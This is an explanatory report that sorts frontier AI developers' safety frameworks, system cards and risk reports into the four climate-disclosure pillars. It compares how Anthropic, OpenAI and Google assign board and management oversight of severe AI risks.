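# Frontier AI developers' safety reports sorted by the four categories of climate disclosure

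## The climate disclosure template and the documents AI developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, publish documents about the severe harm their AI models could do and the steps the companies take to prevent it. The dangers include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over the models. Each company names and organizes these documents differently, so a reader comparing them on a single point, such as who can stop a release, has to look in a different place for each company.

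Climate reporting by companies has had a shared structure since 2017, with four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) chose them as core elements of how organisations operate. None of the headings is specific to climate, so a reader can also sort AI safety documents under them and see which ordinary questions about a company's handling of risk have public answers.

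### The task force and what became of it

In April 2015 the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB concluded that investors, lenders and insurers needed better information to price climate risk. In December 2015 it set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), chaired by Michael Bloomberg, with members from banks, insurers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. The TCFD published its final, voluntary recommendations in June 2017, after a public consultation on a draft. The FSB reported that more than 100 firms backed them at the launch. By November 2022 the TCFD counted over 4,000 supporting organisations in more than 100 countries,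 though stating support is much easier than producing a complete report.

The TCFD disbanded in October 2023 after publishing its sixth and last status report. The FSB asked the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, to monitor companies' climate reporting from then on. The Foundation had formed the International Sustainability Standards Board in 2021, and the board's draft climate standard of March 2022 covered elements of all eleven TCFD disclosures. In June 2023 the board issued the final standards, IFRS S1 for sustainability matters in general and IFRS S2 for climate. Both keep the TCFD's four headings. IFRS S1 applies them to any sustainability-related risk that could affect a company's prospects, so the template already covers more than climate.

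### The eleven recommended disclosures

Under each heading, or pillar, the TCFD made one general recommendation and asked for two or three specific items, which it called recommended disclosures. The examples here are for an imaginary flour company.

Governance covers responsibility at the top of the company:

- (a) How the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities. Example: a board committee reviews the company's exposure to drought twice a year.
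- (b) What managers do to assess and manage them. Example: the head of purchasing reports to the chief executive on crop failures among suppliers.

Strategy covers the effect on the business:

- (a) Which risks and opportunities the company has identified over the short, medium and long term. Example: wheat prices may jump after next year's harvest, and the coastal mill may flood every few years by 2050.
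- (b) What these do to the company's business, strategy and financial planning. Example: the company has budgeted $40 million to move the mill inland.
- (c) How well the strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. Example: profits survive 2°C of warming with a high carbon tax but fall by a third at 4°C.

Risk management covers procedure:

- (a) How the company identifies and assesses climate risks. Example: engineers score every mill for flood and heat risk once a year.
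- (b) How it manages them. Example: any mill above a set score must build flood defences.
- (c) How these processes fit into the company's overall risk management. Example: flood risk sits in the same register as fraud and currency losses, on the same scale.

Metrics and targets covers measurement:

- (a) Which metrics the company uses to assess climate risks and opportunities. Example: litres of water per tonne of flour.
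- (b) Its greenhouse gas emissions and the related risks. Scope 1 means emissions from the company's own sources, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3, which companies report "if appropriate", those from suppliers and customers. Example: 20,000 tonnes from the mills' boilers and lorries, 90,000 from bought electricity and 1.5 million from wheat farms and other suppliers.
- (c) Which targets it uses, and how it is performing against them. Example: the company aims to cut its own emissions by 40% between 2020 and 2030, and had cut them by 22% by 2025.

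The TCFD's general recommendations on strategy and on metrics and targets apply "where such information is material", which in financial reporting means that it could change an investor's or lender's decision. Its recommendations on governance and risk management have no such condition. The TCFD named one quantity that companies should report, emissions, and one kind of scenario that they should consider, a world that warms by 2°C or less. It left other choices to the company. The TCFD's scenarios are hypothetical futures for testing a plan, not forecasts.

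Alongside the eleven items, the TCFD set out seven principles for good disclosure. Several are directly relevant to the AI documents: information should be specific and complete, consistent over time, comparable among companies in a sector, and verifiable.

### What the AI developers publish

The TCFD designed its disclosures to fit into a company's mainstream financial filings, so a climate report normally follows the financial year and covers the whole company. AI developers instead issue safety documents when they release a model, change a policy or are required by law to produce one. The TCFD wrote for people with a financial stake in a company and asked how climate change would affect that company, whereas AI developers write mostly about how their models could affect people outside the company.

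How much a document can contribute under the four headings depends on its scope and on whether the company is stating what it intends to do or reporting what it did. A test result for a single model may reveal little about the company's other models. A policy can supply the process descriptions that several of the eleven disclosures call for, but only a later report of results can show performance against a target.

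### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It sets capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and describes how the company will test for them and respond. All three developers have one. Each applies across the company's frontier models and mainly describes what the company intends to do.

Anthropic released the oldest of them in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. That was the fifth version in less than five months, counting from the complete rewrite in February. Such frequent revision makes consistency over time hard to judge without the marked-up comparisons that Anthropic posts with most versions. When Anthropic last updated the policy's page, on 2 December 2026, it still listed 3.4 as the newest version.

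A framework can contain both a developer's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. One column of the central table in Anthropic's framework lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry column on its own, so anyone quoting the policy as a promise has to check which column the words come from.

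Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists three earlier versions, the first from May 2024. The laboratory's safety documents appear under Google's name or its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the least settled case. Version 2 dates from April 2025. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its new model, Astra, had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra, and it appears not to have published a replacement by early December. Version 2 is therefore the text to use, though OpenAI has been planning to change it.

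### System cards and model cards

A system card accompanies a model and reports how the developer tested it, how it behaved and which safeguards apply to it. The card consists mainly of results. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this name and issue the cards model by model, so neither company has a single current card that covers all its systems.

Google publishes a shorter version under the name "model card". Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that such cards are meant to give essential information, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and that Google may revise them, for example when it improves a model and tests it again. Google DeepMind's running list, *Model cards*, gives one date per card, nearly always the date of the last update, so a reader cannot tell from the list alone whether a card was available on the day its model came out.

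The list's entry for Gemini 4 Argon was updated on 13 October 2026. Google has announced at least two more Gemini 4 models since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon on 28 October as the company's strongest model, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model for coding and analysis on 18 November. The list had no card for Carbon in early November, though cards for both models may have been added since. Argon is the safest reference point for Gemini 4, but it is no longer the top of Google's range.

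### Risk reports

In a risk report, the developer goes further than in a card by judging the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. The report contains results and a good deal of argument about what they mean.

Anthropic began requiring regular Risk Reports when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It commits to explaining in them whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, publishing them online with some redactions, and seeking independent outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers several models and includes notes on unreleased ones. That breadth is fairly new, since a report Anthropic published in February covered only the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

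Google still reports on one model at a time. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, runs to more than ninety pages and assesses each type of risk separately. Google DeepMind puts its full test results and mitigation plans in such safety reports and summarises them in the model card, so the two are best read together.

*Path to Astra*, a web post dated 1 September 2026, reports OpenAI's most serious recent finding, that Astra is the first of its models to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The post also discusses the safeguards that this level requires. It covers the same subject as a risk report on one model and one danger, but does not assess more generally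 what OpenAI's models could do.

### Roadmaps and compliance frameworks

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced with the February 2026 rewrite. It contains the company's goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments.

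The Roadmap covers the company and states its intentions, while a companion document, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, reports outcomes. The live Roadmap shows only the goals that remain. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals that Anthropic has completed, retired or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic moved several goals there, including one that it had finished almost three months early and another that it retired in its existing form.

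The newest type of document is the framework written to satisfy a law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the company and describes procedures such as model reporting, incident response and the use of outside experts. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

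Anthropic similarly limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and handles further legal duties in separate compliance frameworks. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, while the compliance frameworks deal with statutory definitions that may set specific thresholds.

### Main documents in force on 6 December 2026

| Kind | Document | Developer | Date | Covers | Mainly |
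|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic | In effect from 8 July 2026 | Company | Intentions |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI | April 2025; rewrite reported August 2026 | Company | Intentions |
| Safety framework | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Google | 17 April 2026 | Company | Intentions |
| System card | One for each major model | Anthropic, OpenAI | Varies by model | One model | Results |
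| Model card | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | Updated 13 October 2026 | One model | Results |
| Risk report | Risk Report | Anthropic | August 2026 | Several models | Results and argument |
| Risk report | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | Google | October 2026 | One model | Results and argument |
| Post on a capability threshold | Path to Astra | OpenAI | 1 September 2026 | One model | Results |
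| Roadmap | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic | Introduced February 2026; goals revised 19 October 2026 | Company | Intentions, with outcomes in the archive |
| Compliance framework | Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | Company | Intentions |

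## How passages from safety documents are sorted into the four categories

Sorting the documents takes four steps:

1. Choose the documents.
2. Translate each of the TCFD's eleven recommended disclosures into a question about AI.
3. Assign each relevant passage to the question that it answers most directly.
4. Grade how fully a developer's passages, taken together, answer each question.

Researchers have used much the same approach on climate reports. In *CHATREPORT*, Ni, Bingler and colleagues (2023) built a tool in which a language model reads a company's sustainability report and answers eleven questions written by experts on the team, one for each TCFD item. The team also tried asking the model to summarise what a report disclosed on each item, but the experts found that questions brought out more detail.

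Companies can write at length about one category and neglect another. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research on misleading environmental claims, describes sorting text by TCFD category as a way to find such gaps.

### Choosing the documents

Documents in force on 6 December 2026 count as disclosure, whether they state intentions or report results. Older versions matter only where they show what a company had promised. Financial filings count too, because the TCFD meant its recommended disclosures to appear there. News reports can help a reader check a company's answer, but they are not the company's own disclosure.

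A reader who opens only one kind of document will miss a lot of information. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, reviewed the formal reports of 50 large companies, half of them in technology. Its *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that companies sometimes mentioned in these reports that they had published system cards but left out their findings.

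### The eleven questions

| TCFD item | Question about AI |
|---|---|
| Governance (a) | How does the board oversee severe risks from the company's AI models? |
| Governance (b) | Which managers assess and manage those risks, and what can they decide? |
| Strategy (a) | Which risks and opportunities from its AI has the company identified over the short, medium and long term? |
| Strategy (b) | How do they affect its business, strategy and financial planning? |
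| Strategy (c) | How well would its strategy hold up in different futures, including one with strict limits on advanced AI? |
| Risk management (a) | How does the company identify and assess severe risks from its models? |
| Risk management (b) | How does it reduce and control those risks? |
| Risk management (c) | How do these processes fit into its overall risk management? |
| Metrics and targets (a) | Which measures does it use to assess those risks? |
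| Metrics and targets (b) | How much harm or residual risk comes from its own use of its models, and how much from use by others? |
| Metrics and targets (c) | Which targets has it set for those risks, and how is it performing against them? |

"Severe risks" here means the dangers that the safety frameworks address. The TCFD asks about opportunities under governance, strategy and metrics, but the translation includes them only under strategy because the safety documents are mostly about danger.

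Two of the questions could not be adapted just by replacing climate with AI. A world that warms by 2°C or less is a hard test for an oil company, because governments and businesses would have cut emissions steeply. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a future with strict limits on advanced AI.

The question about emissions was harder to translate because climate reports share a unit, the tonne of greenhouse gas, and AI developers have no equivalent. The translated question keeps only the distinction between what a company does itself and what its customers do.

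### Risk to the company and risk to the world

The TCFD asks about effects on the company, but safety documents mostly describe effects on other people, so an important passage may not contain the information the TCFD asks for.

Reporting standards distinguish two tests of what information matters. The TCFD uses financial materiality, which depends on whether information is relevant to the decisions of investors and lenders. Impact materiality covers information about significant effects on people, society or the environment, which governments, academics and civil society groups want to know about.

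Suppose a developer reports that its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. This has impact materiality, but it does not answer the question about business and financial planning. The developer would answer that question by reporting, for example, that it held the model back for three months and lost $200 million in sales.

In the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". The company's first Risk Report under the rewritten policy similarly assessed how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose.

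On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it had to disclose the risks to investors in the filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company said this could lead to safety incidents, government intervention or damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business". Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

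The two kinds of document can describe the same dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in a filing for investors, a company has to explain how a danger would affect their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus.

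A formula in Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), *AI Governance through Markets*, helps to show why the two tests can give different answers. It adjusts the value of an AI investment for risk:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that uncertainty. If the expected return is $100 million, the variation is $30 million and λ is 1, the investment is worth $70 million. If it also exposes strangers to $1 billion of harm that the company will never have to pay for, it is still worth $70 million to the investor. The harm changes the result only if lawsuits, regulation or lost customers turn it into a cost for the company.

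Tomei and colleagues think that insurance, audits and standardised disclosures could make that happen more often, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) take a more financial approach in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They want companies to report effects on their operations, customers or financial results instead of abstract AI capability. If that were the only test here, many of the results in system cards would be left out.

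The sorting therefore uses different tests for different questions:

- Under governance, risk management, and metrics and targets, passages about harm to the world count. A board can oversee that kind of risk as well as the financial kind, and a company can test for it.
- Under Strategy (a), either kind of risk counts, but a full answer has to say over what period it might arise.
- Under Strategy (b) and (c), only effects on the company and its plans count.

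This reading is generous to the developers, because a strictly financial one would leave more of the eleven questions unanswered. It still has some basis in the TCFD, since emissions, the one quantity that the TCFD names, measure a company's effect on the climate.

### Assigning each passage

A passage can be a paragraph, a table or a whole page. It belongs in the category that fits its main point, even if some of its words suggest another. For example, a paragraph about how engineers test a model belongs under risk management, even if it mentions in passing that the board receives the results.

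Ni and colleagues gave their tool a separate rule for each question to stop the answers from overlapping. The answer about the board had to leave out the company-wide risk system, and the answer about resilience had to leave out how the company identifies and manages risks. The same boundaries are useful for AI documents, where one page often covers testing, safeguards and the people who approve a release.

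Sorting takes judgement, even with good rules. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, asked eleven language models to sort climate passages into the four categories and compared the results with existing labels. They used macro-F1, a score that gives each category equal weight and penalises both passages wrongly put into a category and passages wrongly left out. A perfect score is 1. Without any sorted examples, the models averaged 0.59 on extracts from company reports and 0.64 on short examples from the TCFD's list.

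On the company reports, the models did best on average when the prompt gave only a one-sentence definition of each pillar, and worse when it also included the eleven disclosures or 27 detailed criteria. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made the models focus on single keywords rather than the overall meaning of long, mixed passages.

Most of these models were small or already old in 2026, so stronger ones may well do better. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the labels, a known problem with climate datasets. Still, the models had only four categories to choose from, and sorting passages into eleven questions is harder. Two careful people could disagree about where some passages from the AI documents belong.

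### Coverage grades

Each developer gets one grade per question, based on all its public documents. The examples below are invented answers to the question about targets.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The documents answer every part of the question with specific facts that a reader could check. | "By December, outside testers should need at least 40 hours to get past our safeguards. In June they needed 31. Their report is online." |
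| Partial | The documents answer only part of the question, or answer it in terms too general to check. | "By December, outside testers should need at least 40 hours to get past our safeguards." The company never reports its progress. |
| Empty | No passage answers the question, even if some mention the subject. | "We are always working to make our safeguards stronger." |

The grade measures disclosure, not safety. A developer that misses its target and publishes the result can get a full grade, while a more careful company that publishes nothing gets an empty one. Ni and colleagues' tool scores reports from 0 to 100 for how well they follow the TCFD's guidance, and they similarly warn that a high score does not show that a company has done anything about climate change.

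Several earlier studies recorded only whether a disclosure was present. One was the TCFD's automated review, which did not assess the quality of the information, according to *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021).

Partnership on AI's 2025 review also counted topics as covered or not, but added comments on quality. Of the 50 companies it reviewed, 84% covered the risk of breaking laws and regulations, and 58% covered their board's involvement with AI. Only 10% described the concerns or views of outside groups, and 6% covered effects on national or global security. Companies often listed risks such as bias without saying how likely or severe they were, and such a list would get at most a partial grade in this report. Almost everything they disclosed about effects on people and society was in words instead of numbers.

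Climate reporting is a useful comparison for the empty grades. Six years after the TCFD issued its eleven recommendations, only 4% of companies disclosed in line with all of them, according to IAS Plus' *TCFD publishes its 2023 status report* (2023). Those companies had a template for climate disclosure, while the AI developers had no such template for their safety documents when they wrote them.

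### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft template released for testing in July, contains ten items under almost the same four headings as the TCFD's. It is meant for any company that develops or uses AI, including banks, hospitals and shops. The template is voluntary and is intended to help companies apply existing reporting standards, such as IFRS S1, to AI, not to create a new one.

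| Heading | Item in the draft | Closest TCFD item |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. The board's oversight | Governance (a) |
| Governance | 2. Management's role | Governance (b) |
| Strategy | 1. Risks and opportunities, and their effects on strategy, business model and financial position | Strategy (a) and (b) |
| Strategy | 2. Impacts of the company's AI strategy on people, society and the environment | None |
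| Strategy | 3. Interests and views of stakeholders | None |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management | 1. Processes for identifying, assessing and prioritising, and how they fit into overall risk management | Risk management (a) and (c) |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management | 2. Policies, commitments, actions and resources | Risk management (b) |
| Metrics and targets | 1. How the company tracks whether its approach works | Metrics and targets (c), in part |
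| Metrics and targets | 2. Metrics | Metrics and targets (a) |
| Metrics and targets | 3. Goals, targets or objectives | Metrics and targets (c) |

The draft's main addition is impacts, which it defines as effects on people, society and the environment. It reserves "risks and opportunities" for what could affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the harm to patients would be an impact and a lawsuit against the developer would be a risk. The passage about biological weapons does not fit the TCFD's question about business planning, but it would fit the draft's second strategy item.

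Keeping the TCFD's eleven items preserves a test of resilience under different scenarios, for which the draft has no explicit item. The draft does suggest that companies consider how durable their competitive advantages are, given the pace of change, and how AI could affect their finances over different periods. But a company could do both without testing its plans against any alternative scenario.

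The draft also names no single quantity that every company should report, whereas the TCFD named emissions. Partnership on AI says metrics for AI are at an early stage and many of AI's effects do not suit numerical measurement. The draft covers much more than severe risk, including jobs, human rights and energy use, so a company could write a long report under its headings with very little about catastrophe.

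In an annex to the draft, Partnership on AI rates existing documents by their usefulness to different readers. It rates system cards as primary reading for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but one step lower for investors. It rates filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as primary reading for investors and of limited use to safety researchers.

### One framework sorted page by page

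OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has 20 numbered pages, few enough to sort one at a time. Each page goes in the category that covers its main subject.

| Pillar | Pages | Number of pages | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 18–20 | 3 | Who is responsible, and how OpenAI changes the framework |
| Strategy | None | 0 | |
| Risk management | 3–15 and 17 | 14 | Risk assessment, safeguards, incidents, security and outside experts |
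| Metrics and targets | None | 0 | |
| Hard to place | 16 | 1 | Model reporting |
| Outside the pillars | 1–2 | 2 | Introduction |

Risk management takes up 70% of OpenAI's framework. Pages 3 to 10 and page 17 are mainly about identifying and assessing risk, and pages 11 to 15 are mainly about reducing it. No page is mainly about how these processes fit into OpenAI's overall risk management.

The lack of strategy pages is not surprising, because OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how it meets legal duties on severe risks. Its other documents may contain answers that this one lacks. A page count also measures only how much space a topic takes up. Page 9 counts as one full page, although about half of it concerns harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet defined any risk tiers.

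### Passages that could go in more than one place

Capability thresholds are the most common difficulty in sorting. Pages 7 to 10, four of the fourteen risk management pages, set out OpenAI's risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI says its tiers for cyberattacks are meant to "quantify model capabilities", so they could be mistaken for metrics. They also look a little like targets, since the company sets them in advance.

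The same sorting problem arises with flood disclosures by the flour company from the TCFD examples. A rule that the mill must close when the river reaches three metres is part of a process. Today's river level is a metric. A plan to build defences against a four-metre flood by 2030 is a target.

A capability threshold goes under risk management because it determines when the company strengthens its safeguards or holds a model back. A model's test result is a metric, and a promise to have stronger safeguards ready by a certain date is a target. Counting the tiers as metrics would move four pages out of risk management. The remaining ten would still be half of the framework, and strategy would still have no pages.

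Page 16, on model reporting, is harder to categorize. It explains that OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. Every six months the company decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and it may run lighter tests when a model changes.

The page discusses results but does not contain any, so it does not belong under metrics. None of the TCFD's eleven items covers how a company will publish its findings. The closest fit is risk management, because much of the page is about when OpenAI will reassess a model. Placing it there would bring the total to fifteen pages. Any test results in the reports themselves belong under metrics.

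A deadline can also make a governance commitment look like a target. On the last two pages, OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days. These commitments stay under governance because the deadlines are for carrying out a procedure, and OpenAI could meet every one of them while the risk from its models grew. A promise to halve the number of serious safety incidents within 12 months would be a target.

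## Governance disclosures on who oversees and who decides

The TCFD's two governance items cover how the board oversees a risk and what managers do about it. A company can respond to either one with a rule or a record. The flour company gives a rule if it states that a board committee reviews its exposure to drought twice a year, and a record if it reports that the committee met in March and October and turned down a plan for a mill on a flood plain. Readers can learn from rules who is responsible, but they need records to find out whether those people did anything. Most of what the AI developers publish about governance consists of rules.

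### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic set up the Trust with five trustees, whose backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees own no shares themselves, so they would lose no money if a delayed release hurt the company's value.

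The board and the Trust both receive Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic takes each report through four steps:

1. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
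3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, review the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.

The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the managers have made it. They have to approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. Suppose Anthropic found that a model could help terrorists make a chemical weapon, but wanted to release it because a rival's model already gave the same help. The chief executive and the Responsible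 Scaling Officer could not approve that report without the board and the Trust.

The extra check makes sense because, in a race, developers could justify almost any release by saying that their rivals do the same. But the policy does not define a "major role", and it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about its interpretation. The officer is one of the two managers whose decision might need approval, and can therefore influence whether it does. The directors could still intervene, because they have authority over the executives whatever the policy says.

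A reader may not be able to tell from a Risk Report whether the board and the Trust had to approve it. Anthropic must include an analysis of its competitors if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on an argument about marginal risk. It needs approval from the board and the Trust only if that argument plays a major role, so a report could include the analysis without needing their approval.

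In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published through the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested a simpler trigger, under which the board would have to approve any model above a certain level of capability before Anthropic deployed it. They thought procedural commitments like this would place little burden on Anthropic and make it meaningfully more accountable.

### The Trust's power to demand an outside review

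Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to require an external review of a whole Risk Report or particular sections. It must also approve the reviewers. The review can be public or private, so the Trust could use this power without the public finding out.

Unless the Trust requests a full external review, Anthropic must arrange one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. Williams and Freund called these conditions narrow, but they wrote before the Trust gained its new power.

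External review also comes late in the process. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within another 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have approved the report more than a month before those comments appear. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

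### OpenAI's board committee and its Irish subsidiary

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversees severe risks. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

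That is a clear veto, and Anthropic's policy does not spell out an equivalent. But Anthropic is more specific about what information its directors receive. They get a particular set of documents at least every six months, whereas OpenAI's framework has no timetable and lets the committee ask for what it considers necessary.

The companies also differ in how they take competitors into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, but it would not need special board approval.

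According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for following the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to both this board and the Safety and Security Committee.

It is unclear what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with a release. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers for details of release decisions to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which does not mention the Irish board.

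### Google's governance section

Google added a governance section of three sentences and 57 words to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.1. Google describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly defined responsibilities at all levels of the organisation. It also says it has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. The section contains no job titles and does not mention a board or a committee.

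Other parts of the framework are similarly vague. When a model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research or misalignment, "the appropriate governance function" has to find the residual risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal use. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework. Either phrase could mean a committee of directors, a group of managers or something else.

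A GovAI researcher made much the same complaint in the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calling the governance section thin and noting that it omits who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. This was one person's view, and the researcher welcomed the new version overall, but the criticism is easy to confirm by reading the section. Google may well have detailed internal arrangements, as large companies usually do, but the framework does not disclose them.

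### Management's role

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on Risk Reports. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy, proposes changes to the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. Anthropic does not explain in the policy who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

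OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model that the Preparedness Framework covers:

- The group first looks at test results and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper research if the results are unclear.
- If the model has crossed one, the group reads a report on the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards or call for stronger ones.
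- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk.

The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms. It can also make decisions without the group, which does not have the power to "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. This stops a committee from holding up an urgent decision, but the chief executive both chooses the advisers and can go ahead without them. On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a stronger position, since the officer's approval is part of the decision.

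It is less certain who now prepares the evidence at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, so even if the report is correct, it does not mean that OpenAI abolished the group. But the group depends on other people's tests and analysis, and readers of the 2025 framework could not tell from it that anything might have changed.

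| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | In-house experts | Safety Advisory Group, using staff reports | Not named |
| Final decision by management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone they designate | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Check by the board | Approval by the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Board may reverse a decision | Not named |
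| Changing the safety framework | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive decides | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review |

### Channels for reporting noncompliance

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

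The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. The company promises to tell the board promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public. It also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

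Anthropic also tells its staff more than it tells the public. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before July, the policy required the company to give the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

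OpenAI allows any employee to report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework through its Raising Concerns Policy. It says it will investigate appropriately and correct substantiated problems, but the framework does not commit it to regularly updating the board on these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

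Google's governance section mentions escalation procedures but does not explain how an employee would use them. Google plans to assess its own adherence to the framework at least once a year and have governance bodies it does not name review the result, but it does not promise to publish the result. Anthropic plans to have a third party check roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

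### Evidence that anyone used these powers

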